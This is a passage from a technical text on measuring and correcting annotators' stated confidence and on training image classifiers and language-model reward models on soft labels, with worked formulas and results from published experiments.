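If overconfidence were a fixed trait, a project could test each annotator once and apply the same correction to everything they label. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested for such a trait in 381 baseball fans. The fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed ten people's weights from photographs, where a guess within ten pounds counted as right. After each test, they estimated their own score.

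| Test | Average estimated score out of 10 | Average actual score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball games | 5.49 | 5.02 |
| Visual puzzles | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Weights | 5.40 | 1.85 |

The same people were about right on the puzzles but greatly overconfident about the weights. How much they overestimated their score on one test poorly predicted how much they overestimated it on another. The average correlation was 0.12, so overestimation on one test accounted for less than 2% of the variation in overestimation on another.

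A third measure, how certain people were when predicting the distribution of everyone's scores, had a much higher correlation of 0.68. However, Li and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the spread of each person's prediction from a figure that was the same for everyone. The correlation therefore shows that some people consistently spread their probability more widely than others, not that the same people are wrong each time.

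Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They find a "core overconfidence" that is stable over short and long periods and correlates with traits such as narcissism. They also acknowledge that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, and simple arithmetic shows how the two sets of results can fit together. If k tests have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their combined score is

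kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.12, three tests give a reliability of 0.29, and twenty give 0.73. Combining enough tests can therefore reveal a trait that a single test can't detect. But an annotator's correction depends on one task, so it makes more sense to measure their calibration on that task than to look for the underlying trait.

### The bird annotators

Calibration is rarely measured in actual labeling projects, but Collins and colleagues calculated an ECE for each of the 89 workers who described birds by dragging bars. Most workers were reasonably calibrated, though a few were very poorly calibrated. The good results are partly due to the many zeros that workers correctly gave to rare features, such as the color purple. These zeros lower the average gap between confidence and accuracy without making the other answers any better calibrated.

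The combined calibration curve shows that, on average, workers gave small probabilities that were too low and large probabilities that were too high. The regularity of these errors should make them easier to correct. Collins and colleagues suggest that workers saved effort by selecting only a few of the plausible options, which left the others at zero, and by rounding up to 100 when an option seemed very likely. That would also explain why 0 and 100 were the most common answers.

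The reference labels are the weak point. Collins and colleagues decided what was correct by averaging the original CUB annotations over all birds of the same species, but each worker was describing a single photograph. If a branch hides the bird's tail, a worker who honestly spreads probability over several shapes looks underconfident, because the species average includes birds with visible tails. A worker who correctly describes an unusual bird can look wrong. Collins and colleagues consider the averages a suitable approximation but stress that they are not definitive, and they did find real mistakes when they checked the workers' answers by hand.

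The general shape of the curve is believable, but each worker described only two birds. That is too few to judge any single worker, because one awkward photograph could ruin their score. The models had also misclassified about half of the pictures. If difficult pictures make people more overconfident, as the older experiments suggest, the same workers might seem less overconfident on ordinary ones.

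### Correcting one person's numbers

To correct an annotator's stated confidence, a project mixes items with known answers into their ordinary work. It then groups their answers to those items by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right.

Suppose an annotator gives 50 of these answers at 90% confidence and gets 36 right, or 72%. Replacing every 90% with 72% would put too much faith in a small sample, since a standard 95% interval for the true figure runs from about 58% to 83%. A cautious project therefore starts from a prior, an initial assumption that it expresses as imaginary answers. A prior worth ten items at 90% adds ten answers, nine of them right:

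(36 + 9) / (50 + 10) = 45 / 60 = 75%.

The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. If the annotator had given only five such answers and got three right, the estimate would be (3 + 9) / (5 + 10) = 80%, well above the raw 60%. The prior can also be based on other annotators' accuracy instead of the stated confidence. If their answers given with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, ten imaginary answers with eight right are a better starting point, and the estimate for the 50 answers becomes 44 / 60 ≈ 73%.

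Counting each level separately uses up a lot of test items, because the answers at 90% reveal nothing about those at 70%. A map with only a few adjustable numbers can use all the answers together. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe one that works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(c / (1 − c)) = A + B × log(r / (1 − r)).

Here r is the stated confidence and c is the corrected one. Logistic regression finds the values of A and B that best fit the annotator's right and wrong answers. When A is 0 and B is 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds. A stated confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 75%, or 3 to 1. A stated confidence of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes 91%, or about 10 to 1.

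| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence with A = 0 and B = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |

A slope below 1 raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, which is the correction the bird annotators' curve needs. The constant A corrects estimates that are too high or too low throughout. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most levels, perhaps because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. A radiologist who fears missing a tumor may likewise overstate the chance of one.

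The map cannot correct answers of 0% or 100%, because their odds are zero or infinite and no slope can change them. Treating 100% as 99% gives a corrected value of 91%, but treating it as 99.9% gives 97%, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. When these answers are as common as they were among the bird annotators, it is better to count how often they are right and correct them separately. When an annotator gives probabilities for several options, the corrected values may not add up to 100%, in which case the project has to divide each by their total.

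Before using a map, the project should test it on items with known answers that it did not use to fit the map. Suppose the map corrects an annotator's 90% to 75%, and the annotator gives 20 new answers at 90%. If 15 are right, the average squared error is 0.21 for the original 90% and 0.19 for the corrected 75%, so the correction helps. If 18 are right, the error is 0.09 for the original and 0.11 for the corrected figure, so the project would do better to keep the original.

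Even 100 items may be too few for these tests. In preliminary simulations, Lichtenstein and colleagues considered a person who says 20% when the true figure is 35% and 80% when it is 70%. Such a person could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test up to half the time. The CIFAR-10S annotators needed 32 seconds per picture, so a test of that length would take each annotator 53 minutes and produce no new labels. It therefore makes sense to fit a map for the whole group first and adjust it for individuals only as their answers accumulate.

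Finding suitable items is harder still. Projects often use items on which experts agreed as their known answers, and those items are likely to be easy. Oskamp's participants were underconfident on easy profiles but overconfident overall, so a map fitted to the easy profiles would have raised their confidence when it needed lowering. Where possible, the answers should come from a source that doesn't favor clear cases, such as later CT scans for a sample of ordinary X-rays.

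### Using agreement when nobody knows the answers

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to correct annotators' stated confidence without knowing the right answers. It treats an annotator's agreement with other annotators as a sign of reliability. The method assumes each item has one true label, so it suits factual questions better than questions of taste.

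The first step combines the stated confidence c with the assumption that all C possible labels are equally likely:

p = c / (c + (1 − c)(C − 1)).

The second step adjusts p for the particular annotator and label:

q = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Here h is how often the annotator chose the label on items where at least one colleague chose it, and f is how often the annotator chose it on items where no colleague did. The result, q, is the probability given to the annotator's chosen label. The remaining probability goes to their second choice, if they gave one, or is split equally among the other labels. The item's soft label is the average of these probabilities across all annotators. If there are fewer than three cases for estimating agreement, the method uses the earlier confidence score instead.

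The formula's first step is questionable. Before accounting for agreement, it lowers a stated confidence of 90% to 75% when there are four labels and to 50% when there are ten. But someone who says "90%" has presumably already considered the number of options, so the formula adjusts for it a second time.

The second step can punish a person for being right. Suppose three people are sorting tweets about vaccines into four categories, and two of them have misunderstood the definition of "vaccine-hesitant". The third applies it correctly. That person uses the label on 20% of the tweets where a colleague used it and on 40% of the others. Their stated 90% becomes

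(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 60%.

A colleague who shares the misunderstanding might have rates of 80% and 10%, which would raise the same stated 90% to 96%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable when poor annotators agree with each other.

They tested the correction by training a language model to classify texts from two datasets. On 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, it raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 74.5 to 75.2 and lowered the ECE from 0.106 to 0.099. On 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten topics, it made both results worse, lowering F1 from 71.1 to 70.4 and raising the ECE from 0.096 to 0.118. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of labels and the smaller overlap between annotators. The double allowance for the number of labels may also have contributed.

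These differences are small, and results varied a lot between rounds of testing. The test sets also consisted mainly of items that annotators had labeled confidently and unanimously, so they could hardly show harm to annotators who were right but in the minority. Even a small set of known answers seems a safer basis for correction than agreement between annotators. Without known answers, low agreement is a good reason to check an annotator's work before reducing its weight.

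### Putting a number on "probably"

When an annotator marks an answer "probably", there is no number to correct. One way to get a number is to ask readers how much confidence the word conveys. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 hedged sentences written by language models and had five online workers score the confidence of each from 0 to 100.

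The workers disagreed widely. The researchers identified a group who had followed the instructions carefully, and kept only scores within one standard deviation of that group's average for each level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, or 26%. About 68% would have remained if everyone's scores had followed a bell curve with the careful group's average and spread. Carelessness explains some of the difference, since some workers gave 100 to refusals to answer the question. But the filter also removes scores from people who honestly read a phrase differently, so the remaining scores make hedges look more precise than they are.

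Another way is to check how often a particular person is right when they use the word. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by confidence. Those he considered "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%, which is higher than most readers would expect from the word "doubtful".

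Soft labels should reflect how likely an answer is to be right, so the record of outcomes is a better guide than readers' scores. The earlier procedure works unchanged, and nobody has to decide what a word like "probably" means in general. If an annotator's "probably" is right on 33 of 50 items with known answers, and other annotators' "probably" is right 75% of the time, a prior worth ten items gives (33 + 7.5) / 60 ≈ 68%. Readers' scores are still useful when there are no known answers, or when the aim is to learn how a listener will understand a hedge.

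Wu and colleagues used a third method, trying several ways to convert a five-point confidence scale into percentages. They chose values from 60% to 100% because these gave the best classification results. This may produce a good classifier, but it is not evidence that answers with the lowest grade are right 60% of the time.

### Training people

Feedback can make people better calibrated. In a 1958 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by 48% on average, and 13 of the 14 improved. Among six people who received no such feedback, the gap grew by 36%.

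The improvement from training does not always carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that trained participants did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. Cutting the training to three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so a project can save money by testing people first.

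Years of feedback on a single task seem to work best for correcting people's confidence. In 1967 and 1968, the US Weather Bureau's forecast probabilities of rain for the period immediately ahead differed from the observed frequencies by only three percentage points on average. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports little or no overconfidence among weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, whom Gideon Keren studied in 1987. All three groups regularly find out whether they were right, which most annotators never do.

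Training can also teach people to give their overall accuracy as their confidence every time. Their confidence is then well calibrated but uninformative, like the radiologist's 20% for every patient. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore suggest giving trainees a second score for how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Oskamp's experiment suggests that teaching the task itself may be a better use of time than calibration training. He split the undergraduates into two matched groups. One group learned about its calibration and lowered its average confidence from 78% to 74%, while its accuracy stayed at 68%. The other learned a few simple rules for reading the profiles, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%. Calibration error fell more in the second group (from 0.17 to 0.10) than in the first (from 0.15 to 0.11). With only 28 people,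 the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But a statistical map can lower someone's confidence without any training, and it can't make their answers more accurate. Either kind of training changes how often answers given with 90% confidence are correct, so the project has to refit its maps afterwards.

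## Training classifiers on labels that carry doubt

After correcting its annotators' confidence, a project can train a classifier on the corrected values with the standard cross-entropy loss, which already accepts soft labels.

### Why the loss teaches the stated probability

Suppose an annotator is 70% sure that a picture shows a truck and gives the other 30% to automobile. If t is the label's probability for truck and p is the model's, the loss is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), and its slope is

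dL/dp = (p − t) / (p(1 − p)).

Training raises p when it is below t, where the slope is negative, and lowers p when it is above t, where the slope is positive. With the soft label, t is 0.7, so p settles at 0.7. With a hard label, t is 1 and the slope is negative for every p below 1, so the model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident.

| Model's probability for truck | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the 70/30 label |
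|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Nearly all of the 1.39 comes from the automobile class, which has a probability of 0.3 in the label but only 0.01 in the model's prediction (0.3 × −log 0.01 = 1.38).

Even a perfect match leaves a loss of 0.61. For any number of answers, cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σₖ tₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ tₖ log tₖ + Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ / pₖ).

The first part, the entropy, measures how spread out the label is and doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the model matches the label and positive otherwise. For the model at 0.99, the divergence is 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78. Researchers also use KL divergence to score how closely a trained model reproduces the annotator distribution.

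Training adjusts a classifier's raw scores, which are then converted into probabilities. The slope of the loss for each raw score is pₖ − tₖ. When the model gives truck a probability of 0.99, the hard label produces a slope of −0.01, which pushes truck's score up slightly, while the soft label produces a slope of 0.29, which pushes it down strongly. A probability of 0.70 requires the score for truck to exceed the score for automobile by 0.85, and a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6. A probability of 1 would require an infinite gap, so training on a hard label can keep widening the gap for as long as it runs.

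Software that accepts only hard labels can still use the 70/30 label if it lets the user weight examples. The user includes the picture twice, labeled "truck" with a weight of 0.7 and "automobile" with a weight of 0.3. The two weighted losses add up to the soft-label loss. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, tried this with four simple kinds of classifier. The method did better than hard labels for logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy, but worse for a support vector machine, which uses a different loss.

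### The CIFAR experiments

The case for soft labels in image recognition rests largely on CIFAR-10H, the dataset with about 51 hard labels per picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected its 511,400 judgments for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They argued that a majority label is the best target only if everyone always picks the majority answer. To test this, they trained eight types of image network on either the share of votes each category received or the usual hard labels.

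On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, training on the vote shares raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy by 29%. On less familiar pictures, such as zebras labeled as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell by 38%. The networks became much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones. Later studies have mostly found the same pattern of small gains in accuracy and larger gains in the quality of the probabilities.

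Collins, Bhatt and Weller then asked whether six people typing probabilities could replace the 51 voters. They tried different kinds of labels on 900 pictures, most of them ambiguous, and kept the original hard labels on another 6,100. The table shows how the resulting models did on held-out CIFAR-10H labels. The calibration error is related to ECE, and lower is better in both columns.

| Labels for the 900 pictures | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
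|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 annotators | 1.325 | 0.201 |
| CIFAR-10S, about 6 annotators | 1.369 | 0.203 |

The two sets of human labels performed about equally well, given the margins of error of 0.07 on their cross-entropy, and both were far better than hard labels. The labels in the second row gave the model no information about the 900 pictures, yet they improved its calibration as much as the human labels did. Any label that discourages certainty on ambiguous pictures seems to improve calibration, and people's knowledge of the pictures improved only the cross-entropy.

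Label smoothing uses this effect deliberately and needs no extra annotation. It takes a small share of each hard label, here 5%, and spreads it evenly over all the categories. Smoothed labels gave a calibration error of 0.175, compared with 0.184 for the best version of CIFAR-10S, and the models coped better with pictures that an attacker had subtly altered. Their cross-entropy was worse, at 1.368 compared with 1.281. The comparison isn't quite fair, because smoothing changed every label while the annotators changed only 900, and the margins of error are wide. Still, if the only goal is a less overconfident model, it may not be necessary to ask annotators about their doubt. But smoothing can't teach a model which pictures are doubtful, or that a blurry deer is more likely to be a dog than a ship.

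The case for typed probabilities also depends on whether annotators or their time are scarce. With a single annotator per picture, models trained on CIFAR-10S had a loss of 12.57 on the altered pictures, against 19.20 for models trained on one CIFAR-10H vote, which is a large gain. But when Collins, Bhatt and Weller compared the datasets by total annotation time, they found no clear advantage for their own dataset, CIFAR-10S.

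### Filling the gaps in a label

An annotator who gives 70% to truck and 20% to automobile leaves 10% unassigned. Leaving the other categories at zero is risky, because training then moves the model's probabilities for them toward zero. If the picture is actually of a ship, the loss is 6.9 for a model that gave ship a probability of 0.001 and 3.0 for one that gave it 0.05.

Exactly where the 10% goes matters less. With two typed probabilities, Collins, Bhatt and Weller's models had a cross-entropy of 1.287 with an even spread and 1.281 with a selective one, which skipped the categories the annotator had ruled out. With one typed probability, the figures were 1.320 and 1.299. All these differences are well within the margins of error. On held-out CIFAR-10S labels, the selective spread had a larger lead, 2.355 against 2.437, but that could also be chance.

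When the typed numbers already added up to 100, the unticked categories got a share of 10%. The researchers chose this value by trying several on separate validation data. Yes-or-no labels avoid the problem, because whatever an expert does not give to "yes" belongs to "no".

### Averaging annotators or sampling one

Suppose ten people label a picture, and seven say "truck" while three say "automobile". The project can average their votes into one 70/30 label, or keep the votes separate and train the model on a different one in each epoch (one full pass through the data). Over 200 epochs, the picture would be labeled "truck" about 140 times and "automobile" about 60 times.

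Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the two methods have the same expected loss. When the model's probability for truck is p, a "truck" vote gives the raw score for truck a slope of p − 1 and an "automobile" vote gives it a slope of p. The average is

0.7 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × p = p − 0.7,

which is the slope for the 70/30 label. Sampling only adds noise, and it adds most where annotators disagree most.

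Sampling labels seemed to help on CIFAR-10S. When Collins, Bhatt and Weller drew one annotator's soft label for each training step instead of averaging all six, cross-entropy fell from 1.369 to 1.281 and calibration error from 0.203 to 0.184. On CIFAR-10H, which has more annotators, cross-entropy fell only from 1.325 to 1.293. The margins of error overlap.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments suggest that the number of annotators does matter. They trained networks on CIFAR-10H with all the votes, then with fewer, which they simulated by drawing votes at random. With all the votes, sampling and averaging gave nearly identical results, with cross-entropies of 0.505 and 0.510 and an ECE of 0.019 for both. Majority voting was much worse, with a cross-entropy of 0.728 and an ECE of 0.070. With only five votes per picture, the cross-entropy was 0.560 for sampling, 0.586 for averaging and 0.565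 for a third method, which cycles through the votes in a fixed order.

Sampling and cycling beat averaging at every number of votes Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tried, from 5 to 50. But each comparison used only five runs, and none is statistically significant once we correct for the number of comparisons. The reason for the advantage is also unclear. Sampling and cycling led to solutions where small changes in the network's weights affected the loss less, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did not show that this caused the better results. Randomness alone probably doesn't explain them, because cycling in a fixed order did about as well.

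Sampling has to continue throughout training. When the researchers drew new votes only every 50 epochs, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669, most of the way to the result for majority voting, presumably because the model had time to learn to predict each temporary label with high confidence. The votes also have to match the pictures. When the researchers shuffled the vote distributions among pictures, accuracy fell to 12%, barely above chance.

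Averaging seems fine for a project with dozens of annotators per item. With five or six, sampling or cycling is worth trying, since it needs no extra annotation if the project has stored each person's answers separately. Neither method can recover a minority view that none of the annotators hold.

### Corrected labels or softer labels

New annotations can add doubt to a label and also change its most popular answer. Suppose a dataset labels a scrawled digit as a 1, and new annotators split 55% for 7 and 45% for 1. The new soft label includes their doubt, but its most popular answer is now 7. If a model trained on such labels is more accurate, either change could be the reason. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with the original hard ones, so their gains may include both effects.

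Pavlovic and colleagues separated the effect of correcting the labels from the effect of softening them by adding a third set of labels, the new annotators' majority answers. The change from the original labels to the majority labels measures correction, and the change from the majority labels to the soft labels measures softening.

About six of the 480 annotators labeled each digit. About 3,000 digits, many of them hard to read, came from MNIST, a standard collection of real handwriting. About 2,500 more came from Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a neural network blended pairs of digits and another model's probabilities served as the soft labels. The label most annotators chose differed from the original label for about 3% of the real digits and 33% of the generated ones.

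The researchers trained three small networks on each set of labels. The table gives the results for LeNet, the most capable, on test pictures with the new human labels. The soft labels give "unsure" a weight of 0.5.

| Test pictures | Measure | Original labels | New majority | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real digits, annotators unanimous | Accuracy | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| | KL divergence | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
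| Real digits, annotators varied | Accuracy | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| | KL divergence | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Generated digits, annotators unanimous | Accuracy | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| | KL divergence | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Generated digits, annotators varied | Accuracy | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| | KL divergence | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

On real digits, correcting the labels barely changed LeNet's accuracy because the original labels were already good. Across all three networks, correcting the labels changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.7 points, while softening them added 0.9 to 4.9. On generated digits where annotators were unanimous, correcting the labels added 9.0 to 14.8 points and softening them added another 4.0 to 7.1. If only the original and soft labels had been compared, LeNet's whole gain of 18.8 points on these generated digits would have seemed to come from softening, although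 14.8 points came from fixing wrong labels.

The accuracy gains on real digits were modest. Soft labels added 2.9 points on pictures where annotators varied, or about five pictures out of roughly 180. This gain was statistically significant for the two larger networks, but most other gains on real digits were small compared with the variation between runs.

The reduction in KL divergence is much clearer. On real digits where annotators varied, correction lowered it from 2.21 to 1.66, and soft labels lowered it further to 0.67. On pictures where the annotators agreed, soft labels made little difference to LeNet's divergence. The measure somewhat favors soft labels because it compares the model with the same kind of label it trained on. A lower divergence shows that the model learned to reproduce people's doubt, but doesn't show whether that doubt was justified.

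For images on which annotators' labels varied, giving "unsure" a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 changed LeNet's KL divergence only slightly, from 0.669 to 0.660 for real digits and from 0.479 to 0.468 for generated ones. It makes sense to choose the weight that better matches the annotators' instructions.

The soft labels that came with the generated digits were another model's estimates of ambiguity, and they were a poor substitute for human labels. A LeNet trained on them learned to reproduce those estimates. On pictures where annotators varied, its accuracy was 88.0% against test labels from the same source but 56.3% against human labels.

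The networks' confidence supports the same conclusion. If a network has learned people's doubt, its confidence should fall as the share of unsure annotators rises. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlation between confidence and that share was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 after training on majority labels and −0.10 after training on the generated labels. This is evidence against only one way of generating labels, and newer methods may come closer to human judgment.

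Pavlovic and colleagues chose digits and small networks to keep other influences out. Their separation of the two effects is therefore convincing, but the effects may differ in size for photographs, medical scans or text. The researchers also tried four networks on CIFAR-10S, including a small vision transformer, a more modern design. Soft labels again made the models' confidence vary less between training runs. However, that check did not separate correction from softness, so the evidence for the main result still comes from digits.

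### How much miscalibration soft labels can bear

A model trained on soft labels also learns their errors. If annotators state 90% confidence in answers that are right 75% of the time, the model learns to assign those answers 90%.

The relevant comparison, though, is with the hard label, which assigns a probability of 100%. If the true probability is 75%, the squared-error rule adds a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225 for a soft label of 90% and 0.25² = 0.0625 for the hard label. As long as annotators favor the right answer, an overconfident soft label is closer to the truth than a hard label unless it also reaches 100%.

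Underconfidence is more dangerous than overconfidence because it can make soft labels less accurate than hard ones. If annotators report 80% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time, the soft label is off by 15 points and the hard label by only 5. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions, so soft labels are most likely to do harm where hard labels are already fairly accurate.

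De Vries and Thierens tested miscalibrated labels in simulations based on 17 public datasets, on subjects such as credit risk and wine quality. To know the true probabilities, they first trained a model on each dataset and treated its answers as the truth. They then hid some of the information behind those answers, so that what remained left real doubt. Finally, they distorted the true probabilities p to imitate miscalibrated annotators:

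stated probability = p ± (β / ε) × sin(επp).

Here β is the strength of the distortion, which went up to 0.3. When ε is 1, the stated probabilities are too high or too low throughout, and when ε is 2, they are too extreme or too moderate. With β at 0.3, a true 75% becomes 90% in the extreme version and 60% in the moderate one. The researchers also varied the size of the distortion randomly from item to item.

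The best results came from ensembles, groups of models that average their predictions. Ensembles trained on soft labels beat those trained on hard labels under all four kinds of miscalibration, even when the miscalibration was at full strength. But the results were measured by area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on whether the model ranks likely cases above unlikely ones, so a badly overconfident model can still have a perfect AUC.

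De Vries and Thierens therefore also measured how close the predictions came to the true probabilities. Soft labels still did better where the hidden information had created a lot of doubt. Where there was little doubt, the two kinds of label did about equally well, as the arithmetic above suggests. Random errors in the labels did more harm than miscalibration. When these errors were large and the items left little doubt, ensembles trained on hard labels did as well as those trained on soft labels, or slightly better.

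Which kind of label works better also depends on the amount of data. In a simpler simulation, the researchers added random errors to the soft labels and kept the hard labels perfect. The soft labels still gave better estimates when examples were scarce, because each soft label carried more information, but the hard labels did better once there were enough examples.

None of this gives a universal limit, but soft labels may still be worth using on ambiguous items even when the average error is 15 points. On easy items, a much smaller error can make them worse than hard labels, so a project should check its annotators' calibration on those items separately.

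### Text, medicine and larger models

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* tested soft labels on two text datasets. A large pretrained model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on those numbers. In one dataset, ChaosNLI, 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the other, about seven annotators per item rated how polite a text is. The researchers also used 1,103 pictures from CIFAR-10H, which they chose to cover the full range of disagreement.

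| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy improved only on ChaosNLI, while KL divergence fell on all three datasets. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its own figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The gain on text is therefore smaller than the reported average suggests. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model's uncertainty was still only a weak guide to which items people would disagree about.

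*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of 14 training methods, using six datasets and two pretrained models, one of them a large language model. Two of the simplest methods, training on the plain soft label and treating every annotation as a separate example, did best in most cases. They beat more elaborate methods, such as giving more weight to items whose annotators tended to agree with the majority. Separate examples make the dataset much larger and training much slower, so the soft label is more practical when there are many annotators.

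Kurniawan and colleagues also propose soft accuracy, a score that is easier to interpret than KL divergence. For each class, it takes the smaller of the annotators' and the model's probabilities, then adds these up: Σₖ min(tₖ, pₖ). If the annotators split 70/30 and the model gives 99/1, the score is 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71. Ordinary accuracy counts the same prediction as fully correct.

In medicine, de Vries and Thierens used records of 717 urine cultures. Experts had judged whether each patient had a urinary tract infection and rated their confidence from 5 to 10, which the researchers converted into probabilities from 50% to 100%. If an expert gave a rating of 6 or below, they discussed the case with a colleague until they agreed. The best ensembles trained on soft and hard labels predicted the experts' answers equally well, but those trained on soft labels came much closer to the experts' stated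 confidence. Soft labels had no clear extra advantage when training data was scarce, although they did in the simulations.

The experiment had no independent record of which patients had an infection, so it can't show whether the models learned justified doubt or copied the experts' miscalibration. Answering that would require cases with a later, more reliable diagnosis.

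## Training language models on graded comparisons

A chatbot's advice on how to word a difficult email has no right label, unlike a urine culture, which has one even if the expert who reads it is unsure. Developers therefore show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. On many forms, annotators also rate how much better it is, so they can express doubt by choosing "slightly better" or "about the same". The usual training methods discard these ratings and keep only which response the annotator preferred.

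### From choices to scores

To learn from these choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

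A reward model is a language model modified to produce a single score instead of text. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a response's score. This is the cross-entropy for a hard label. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behavior.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It calculates a response's score from the chatbot's own probabilities:

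r = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that is the same for both responses.

Here π is the probability that the chatbot now gives the response, π_ref is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its starting point. The shared term cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the same loss works. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1.1 means that the odds of writing A instead of B have risen about 59,000-fold. The change can be this large because a response can contain hundreds of words, and small changes to the probability of each word multiply together.

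### What developers throw away

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers describe asking annotators whether the chosen response was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". They trained their reward model and ran DPO on only the first two groups, discarding pairs with similar responses. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that this wastes comparisons that annotators spent time on. The usual alternative is to keep these comparisons but record "slightly better" as "better", which removes the annotator's doubt from the data.

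Discarding close comparisons wastes more data as models improve. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 batches, using newer versions of the model for later batches. The share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, because they more often had to choose between two good responses.

The practice has continued since Llama 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the most common approach is to reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbots to use stored facts about them. It had 821 usable judgments but trained its model on only the 291 clearest.

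### A target for each answer

A graded answer can instead become a soft label z between 0 and 1, where 1 means that A is better, 0 means that B is better and 0.5 is a tie. If Δ is the score gap r_A − r_B, the loss is

L = −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ).

This is the cross-entropy from the previous section with two possible answers. Its slope is σ(Δ) − z, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = z, which means

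Δ = log(z / (1 − z)).

For z = 0.75, the target is log(0.75 / 0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1.

| Soft label z | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (a tie) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 1 (a hard preference) | No finite gap |

Suppose the current gap is 3, so the model gives A a 95% chance of winning. Training on a hard preference for A widens the gap a little. Training on "slightly better", coded as 0.75, narrows it, and training on a tie narrows it faster. Converting "slightly better" to "better" therefore reverses the direction of training for this pair.

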